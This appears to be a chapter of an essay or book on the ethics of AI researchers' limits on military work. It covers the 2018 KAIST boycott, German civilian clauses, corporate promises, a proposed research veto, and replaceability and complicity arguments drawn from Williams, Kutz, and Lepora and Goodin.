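Researchers can penalize one another even without a professional body. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a laboratory for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a weapons manufacturer. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with any part of the university until its president promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

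The president gave that assurance almost immediately, adding that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons, and the organisers called off the boycott within days. The threat worked quickly because a university depends on foreign collaborators and the demand was specific. KAIST gave up very little, since it kept the laboratory. The laboratory's announced subjects included command and decision systems, navigation for uncrewed submarines, and object recognition, all of which could contribute to a targeting system without breaking the promise. The boycotters had arranged no way to check on the laboratory afterwards.

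Some German universities have adopted a civilian clause, a rule that limits research to civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and about 70 institutions now have similar clauses. In 2012 Bremen's senate reaffirmed its clause after the founder of OHB, a local space company that was paying for a professorship, called for its removal.

The clauses range from binding rules in a university's constitution to little more than statements of aspiration. Some cover only part of an institution. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was formed in 2009 from a university and a national research centre. The law that merged them restricts only the former centre's work to peaceful purposes, so two colleagues at the institute may work under different rules.

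General-purpose research is again the hard case, because a civilian clause restricts contracts but not who uses the results. A university could accept a car maker's money to work on object recognition in fog and comply fully with its clause, even though the method would be just as useful on a military drone.

Civilian clauses also depend on politicians. In 2014 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt them, and a new government withdrew the requirement in 2019. In 2024 Bavaria prohibited such clauses and told its universities to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it. A state parliament can therefore end a limit that a university has kept for decades, even if the university still wants to keep it.

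### What separated the promises that lasted

The table compares these promises and one from Microsoft, whose terms forbade customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had found no evidence of misuse in an earlier review, but it ordered another, and in September it cut the unit off from some of its services. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, credit a campaign by Microsoft's workers with helping to force this.

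| Promise | How precise | Who outside could see a breach | Cost of a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on autonomous weapons, 2018 | Clear about weapons, unclear about "support" | Hardly anyone, if the work is classified | Embarrassment | Signers disagree about what it requires |
| Google's principles, 2018 | Fairly precise | Staff and journalists, up to a point | Protests and some resignations | Google removed the prohibitions in 2025 |
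| OpenAI's ban on military use | Precise and very broad | Journalists | Little | OpenAI removed it in 2024 |
| Psychologists' guidelines, 2005 | Loose | Hardly anyone | Almost none in practice | The association replaced them |
| Psychologists' ban, 2015 | Precise | Licensing boards, journalists, colleagues | An ethics complaint | Survived a challenge in 2018 |
| KAIST's assurance, 2018 | Precise but narrow | Hardly anyone | Perhaps another boycott | Ended the boycott |
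| Bremen's civilian clause, 1986 | Broad | Students, staff and the university's senate | A public dispute | Still in force after an attempt to remove it |
| Microsoft's terms on surveillance | Fairly precise | Journalists with inside sources | The customer lost some services | Microsoft enforced them in 2025 |

Precise wording isn't enough to make a limit hold. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses was about as plain as a prohibition can be, and OpenAI deleted it. The plain wording made the deletion obvious, and journalists reported it almost at once, but that only helps if somebody then acts on it. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI lost no important customers or staff over the change.

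The consequences of breaking a limit seem to matter more. KAIST stood to lose its foreign collaborators, and a military psychologist risked a complaint to her licensing board. Microsoft faced protests on its own campus and bad press across Europe. At Google and OpenAI, by contrast, keeping the promise meant giving up contracts and annoying the government. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that individuals face different risks too, since a tenured professor can refuse military money much more safely than a junior researcher, and foreign students take extra risks if they protest. When only the people who keep a promise suffer for it, the most vulnerable will tend to give it up first.

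Who can change a rule also matters. Google's leaders wrote the company's principles and could rewrite them. The psychologists can loosen their ban only through a vote of their elected council, with opponents present. The University of Bremen's senate, which includes students and professors, controls its clause. Both bodies can drop a rule, but its supporters get a chance to defend it first.

These few well-known cases aren't a proper sample, because newspapers rarely report the promises that organisations quietly kept or broke. Some promises may have lasted because the organisations gave up little by keeping them. Bremen would have faced a harder choice if its largest funder had been the defence ministry, and Google might have kept its principles if there had been no large military market for AI.

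### A veto over research

Researchers' limits lack enforcement, so *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities, funders and other institutions set up bodies that can block the transfer or deployment of research. A body could act only when a predefined condition was met, such as credible evidence that a military would integrate the work, that somebody would use it to watch a marginalised group, or that it would break international law. Members would decide collectively, people could appeal, and no one could punish a researcher for objecting. People from the communities that military AI harms would sit on these bodies with the same voting power as the technical experts.

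They support the idea with a small mathematical model of why voluntary restraint fails. Each institution chooses a level of restraint, r, between 0 (it accepts any military work) and 1 (it refuses all of it). Its payoff is 0.8(1 − r)R + 0.3r − 0.6r², where R is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage of taking work that others have turned down, the second is the good reputation that restraint brings, and the third is the losses restraint causes.

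If competitors refuse everything, an institution does best by refusing nothing, because all the money is available. If competitors refuse nothing, its best choice is a restraint level of 0.25, to protect its reputation. The only shared level that no institution would want to change is 0.15. Institutions therefore end up with little restraint, even if they would all prefer that everyone showed more.

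The model also includes a chain of people who must cooperate to stop a harmful use. If responsibility is divided equally among n people and each extra person cooperates with a probability of 95%, the share that anyone can effectively enforce is 0.95^(n−1)/n, or about 13% for six people. Combined with a restraint of 0.15, even perfect ethics documents would prevent only about 2% of the harm.

The numbers are invented, so the 2% is not meaningful. The larger weakness is that the model assumes the veto works. Once a veto exists, the formulas set enforcement to 100% and restraint to whatever level the rule requires. The model reasonably explains why universities might abandon their principles one after another, but it is no evidence that a committee would stop them.

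Sahoo and colleagues say that a veto should cover transfer and deployment, not inquiry or publication, though they also suggest that institutions could delay publication while they assess the risks. If publication stays unrestricted, the veto would mainly affect agreements that a university could refuse to sign, such as military grants, partnerships with defence companies and licences for unpublished software. The veto's trigger, "credible military integration", also needs a narrower definition, because it could describe almost any good method for recognising objects.

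Medical research shows that such a veto can work. In the United States, a review board has to approve most federally funded research on human subjects, and a university's managers can't approve a study that the board has rejected. Universities have a financial reason to comply, because the government can suspend the research it funds. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on human subjects for several days.

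The comparison is less encouraging for military AI, because the US government enforces the rules on medical research to protect patients, but in military AI it is often the customer. A university that vetoed Pentagon projects would be using its own authority to turn down a major source of its money, and a hostile legislature could do what Bavaria did. Sahoo and colleagues add that a veto body might be captured by hostile interests, as the psychologists' task force arguably was.

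Protection against retaliation is probably the easiest part of the proposal to adopt first. A university or company could promise in writing that anyone may decline a military project without losing their job, pay rise or place on other teams, and let an outside arbitrator hear complaints. American law similarly bars hospitals that take certain federal funds from punishing staff, such as nurses, who refuse to assist with an abortion. A written promise wouldn't stop the project, but it would be precise, an arbitrator could check whether it was kept, and the employer would be penalized for breaking it. A researcher could then keep to her own limit and lose much less than Turner did.

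## Is a limit worth keeping if someone else will do the work?

An employer's written promise not to punish anyone who declines a military project would make refusing less risky, but refusing might still do little good. If a colleague takes over right away, the military may get almost the same system. Judged by results alone, refusing makes sense for some jobs and does harm in others. Some reasons for refusing don't depend on results, but most of them persuade only people who already think the military's use of the work is wrong.

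### The argument that refusal backfires

The defender of AICRAFT, the DARPA-funded alignment project, asked an anti-war critic to imagine alignment researchers turning down all Pentagon money. In that scenario, the Pentagon would go on building AI with whatever talent remained, and its systems would be less aligned. The researchers would have avoided complicity, but their refusal would have brought about the outcome they feared.

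Anyone who accepts this argument has to accept five claims, of which only the last is moral and the rest are empirical:

1. The military will build the system whether or not the researcher takes part.
2. Whoever replaces her will do the safety work worse, or nobody will do it.
3. Her work makes the system less dangerous overall, even if it also leads the military to use the system more.
4. Her refusal has no other useful effect, such as persuading other people to refuse.
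5. Only the result matters, and not who brings it about.

The evidence that someone else will do the work is good for large programmes. Maven carried on after Google left, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests that it couldn't switch at once.

Claim 2 is less certain. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of a civilian alignment fund and announced 60 grants. Many people evidently want funding for alignment research, but some applicants may be unqualified, and others may have applied because the money was civilian. Replacements are probably harder to find for the problems in AI Forge, which DARPA chose partly because industry neglects them.

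The case for keeping a limit depends on replacements being scarce. If many capable people would take the place of a researcher who refuses, the military will get its alignment research anyway, and her refusal does little damage. Scarcity makes her refusal more damaging, but it also gives her something to bargain with.

### Replaceability in numbers

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a researcher refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military finds a replacement 90% of the time and that the replacement does the job 80% as well. On average the military gets 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of what the researcher would have contributed, so her refusal reduces that contribution by 28%.

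Whether that is good depends on what the work does. In the last row of the table, the replacement is 95% as good at the part of the job that leads to mistaken attacks but only 50% as good at the part that prevents them.

| What the job does | If she takes it | If she refuses | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 100 mistaken attacks | 100 fewer attacks | 72 fewer | 28 more attacks |
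| Causes 100 mistaken attacks | 100 more attacks | 72 more | 28 fewer attacks |
| Causes 100 and prevents 60 | 40 more attacks | About 59 more | About 19 more attacks |

The job in the last row does more harm than good even when she does it, but refusing it makes things worse. That can happen whenever a safety researcher's likely replacement is a skilled engineer who doesn't care much about safety. So the AICRAFT defender's argument holds for some harmful jobs as well as for useful ones, but not for a job that only makes a weapon better at finding people.

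The calculation leaves out what both people would otherwise do. If the replacement gives up similar work at a hospital to join the navy, and the refuser takes the hospital job, her refusal has changed very little. She also rarely knows the real percentages. The person who tells her that someone else will do the work is often trying to recruit her, so she might check the claim by asking how long the post has been vacant.

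### The chemist who is offered a weapons job

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a job offer much like the one in the last row, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist admits that the other man's zeal is part of the reason he wants George.

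Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On that view George should take the job. Williams thought a utilitarian would find this answer obvious, but he himself thought it was wrong.

Williams was arguing against claim 5. If only results matter, George is as responsible for the research he fails to prevent as for research he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility. He replied that people's actions come from commitments around which they have built their lives, such as opposition to chemical weapons. He thought nobody could reasonably expect George to set his commitment aside whenever other people's plans made that useful, and that George would lose his integrity by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that by integrity he meant wholeness, not honesty, and that he wanted to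 point out a consideration utilitarians leave out, not to disprove utilitarianism by counterexample.

A utilitarian might count George's misery in the laboratory as a reason for him to refuse the job. Williams thought this wouldn't work because, if taking the job is right, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian has no good reason to give it much weight.

Even Williams didn't think integrity should always decide the matter. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners from execution by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should. One difference he considered was that Jim's prisoners are real people standing in front of him. A researcher is closer to Jim if they know that an armed patrol boat now at sea mistakes fishing boats for attackers and they are the only person who can correct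 the error, while a researcher deciding whether to join a laboratory that may produce a weapon in ten years is closer to George.

Williams's argument supports refusal by a researcher who is deeply opposed to military work, but not by one who merely finds it distasteful. It may favour accepting the work if a researcher's deepest commitment is to making AI safe. It also gives no researcher grounds for criticising a colleague with different commitments.

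### Taking part without making the difference

Complicity is involvement in a wrong that somebody else commits. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that the firestorm would probably have happened with one fewer. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes his view that each airman still has a lasting moral connection to the deaths that someone who stayed home in Iowa doesn't have. On this view, an airman who said he didn't care because he hadn't changed the number killed would be morally defective.

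Two of Kutz's other examples are close to AI work. Miriam has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she wouldn't need to say this unless she had already accepted that the work connects her to the weapons. In the other example, an engineer designs control modules that his company puts in consumer products and, he has reason to believe, in land mines. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, whatever he thinks of its aims. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model is in much the same position as the engineer.

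Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves without discomfort. She asks instead whether a person's description of her job fits the rules and aims of the organisation that employs her. Her example is an extreme case, a judge in the Nazi SS. By her standard, a tester who can block a failing weapon may coherently say that she protects civilians. The same claim would be less coherent from a tester whose office exists to speed up adoption, even if she ran identical tests.

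A drawback of Kutz's principle, as *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* argues, is that without a causal condition we can't tell which acts are connected to a harm. Miriam's laboratory also has a cleaner and an accountant, and it would be odd to hold them as accountable as Miriam.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, keep the causal condition but loosen it, so that an act counts if it might have been needed. A back-up assassin contributes to a murder even if the first assassin kills the victim, because the first gun could have jammed. The book defines an act's "centrality" as the share of possible ways to commit the wrong, weighted by probability, in which the act is necessary. If the military would replace a researcher 90% of the time, the centrality of her work is about 10%, leaving aside how well the replacement works.

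Lepora and Goodin also describe how much blame a contributor deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose the wrong scores 10 for badness, the researcher is fully responsible for her choice (1), and she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose (0). If her contribution depends only on her centrality, which is 0.1 because she is replaceable, her blame is 1. If nobody could replace her, her blame would be 10. If she were replaceable but wanted the wrong to happen (a shared purpose of 3), it would be 4. If someone forced her to do the work, her responsibility and her blame would both be 0. The units are arbitrary, but being replaceable reduces her blame without removing it.

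When replacement is almost certain, though, the first part of the formula is close to zero. Katz makes this objection about consumers' purchases, arguing that Lepora and Goodin's causal definition seems to bring back the problem that one person makes no difference. Kutz would hold a researcher accountable even when someone else would almost certainly replace her.

A person's closeness to the wrong also matters. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not deserve blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are as much principals in the wrong as the regime is. This distinction supports placing the strictest limits on people who adapt a model for a particular military job.

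Lepora and Goodin write that a complicit act "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", in a passage quoted in the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. The reviewer's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving Jews from the Holocaust. A researcher could accept the job in the last row of the table on these grounds, but she should admit that she is contributing to a wrong.

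All of these accounts assume that somebody commits a wrong. If a navy uses its patrol boat lawfully to stop an invasion, there may be no wrong to be complicit in. People who disagree about complicity in military AI often do so because they judge the wars differently.

### Implicated without being guilty

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia call AI researchers "implicated subjects" instead of using the language of blame. This is the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it. They argue that even AI researchers without military funding are in this position with regard to weapons. Researchers benefit from the salaries, grants, travel and status that come with competition over AI.

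One objection to the argument that someone else will do the work relies partly on an analysis by Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023. Some solicitations for basic research listed long-term relationships with universities or training students for the defence workforce among their aims. Widder and colleagues concluded that the label "basic" gives scientists moral cover while drawing them into a military agenda. On this view, refusing a grant also denies the military a relationship and perhaps some recruits, which the argument leaves out.

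Implication is more useful for explaining why a researcher should care than for deciding what she should do, because almost anyone who pays taxes to a state with an army is implicated in some of what it does. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise avoiding military money where possible. Their advice starts from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm, but a researcher who thinks some wars are justified could accept their account of implication and still take a military grant. They also suggest that people who can't avoid military funding look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action. Secret sabotage would be a terrible idea for a safety researcher, because an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people and nobody would trust her tests again.

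### What a refusal can do beyond withholding work

Claim 4 is the weakest part of the case against limits, because a public limit can make other people less willing to do the work. Suppose five other people could do a job that a researcher refuses, and each independently has a 37% chance of accepting it. The military finds a replacement about 90% of the time. If the researcher's public refusal halves each person's chance of accepting, the military finds one about 64% of the time. The table again assumes that the replacement is 80% as good.

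| People who could replace her | Chance of a replacement, quiet refusal | Chance after a persuasive public refusal | Share of her work removed, quiet | Share removed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 64% | 28% | 49% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 98% | 20% | 21% |

Public refusal therefore matters most for jobs that few people can do. With 20 candidates, even a very persuasive refuser barely affects the outcome, unless the candidates agree to refuse together. Williams thought George's position wasn't public enough for him to set an example. Jeff Dean's position as a chief scientist is, and that is a better reason for Turner to focus on him than the number of hours Dean might withdraw.

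The share of a researcher's work that the military would lose if she refused is also roughly her bargaining power. If it would lose 28% of the value of her work, it should be willing to make concessions worth up to that much to keep her. That might be enough to get her the right to publish, or a pass mark set by someone else, but it probably isn't enough to change how a country fights.

A refusal can also warn people about a risk, but only if the researcher is willing to do some other military work. An admiral learns nothing about the patrol boat from a pacifist, who would refuse any military work, but he learns a good deal if a researcher who has tested three other naval systems declines to work on it, particularly if she gives her reasons.

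After OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement, Nick (2026) asked the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to stop listing the company's jobs, in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*. Another contributor replied that OpenAI might well build a superintelligent system and so needed a good safety team, even if people didn't trust the company. A third said 80,000 Hours should state this openly if it was the reason for working there, and warned that new staff who weren't prepared to resist the company's rhetoric might forget why they had joined.

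The argument for a good safety team is strong if the team can change what the company does. But a safety researcher is also useful because outsiders believe her when she says a model is dangerous, or that it isn't. Foreign officials might doubt her if she also improved her own side's targeting software. A researcher who wants to help verify arms control agreements has more to lose from targeting work than a colleague who only writes code.

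### A fixed rule or a fresh judgement each time

A researcher who accepts all this could still decide case by case. J. J. C. Smart, the utilitarian who wrote the other half of Williams's book, regarded moral rules as rules of thumb that mainly save time. He called it "rule-worship" to keep a rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good. Williams compares such rules to a billing system that lets a few losses through because checking every bill would cost more. Once somebody has checked a bill, there is no point in accepting the loss.

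A researcher's limit mainly protects her from judging badly when a recruiter offers money, appeals to her patriotism and knows more about the project than she does. Deciding case by case could replace a limit that only saved time, but it doesn't remove this danger, because she would be making each decision under those same conditions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she receives 100 offers that would break her limit. If she judges each one, she accepts 90% of the good ones and, by mistake, some bad ones. Each good job she accepts counts as +1 and each bad job as −1. Under a fixed rule, she accepts none and scores 0.

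| Good offers out of 100 | Bad offers she accepts by mistake | Score when she judges each case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | −18 |
| 10 | 5% | +4.5 |
| 50 | 30% | +30 |

A fixed rule is better than judging each case when good exceptions are rare and the researcher is easily misled, but worse when it would exclude many good jobs. A ban on all military work does this, since it covers gearboxes and field hospitals. If a bad job did ten times as much harm as a good job did good, the fixed rule would be better in all three rows. Nuclear command is the clearest example of stakes this high.

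People also defend fixed rules by arguing that the first exception leads to others. The argument holds when each step makes the next one easier to take. OpenAI moved from a ban on military use to classified work in small steps, and each step became the standard for judging the next. Money can have the same effect, because a laboratory that has hired staff with one military grant needs another to keep them. Resignations can too, because when people who object to a deal leave, as Turner did, those who remain are on average more willing to accept the next one.

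One kind of military work is much less likely to lead to the next when something stops people between the steps. Anthropic's last two exclusions served as such a barrier in its talks with the Pentagon. The psychologists' exception for advice on general policy hasn't led them back into interrogations. A researcher who tests helicopter gearboxes can therefore reasonably ignore a warning that she will end up choosing targets, unless her next contract depends on agreeing to whatever the same customer asks.

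She can get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing her rule down early, with the exceptions she would accept, and asking someone who gains nothing from the contract to approve any others. She should also record her reasons for each exception and compare each new offer with her original rule rather than with the last job she accepted.
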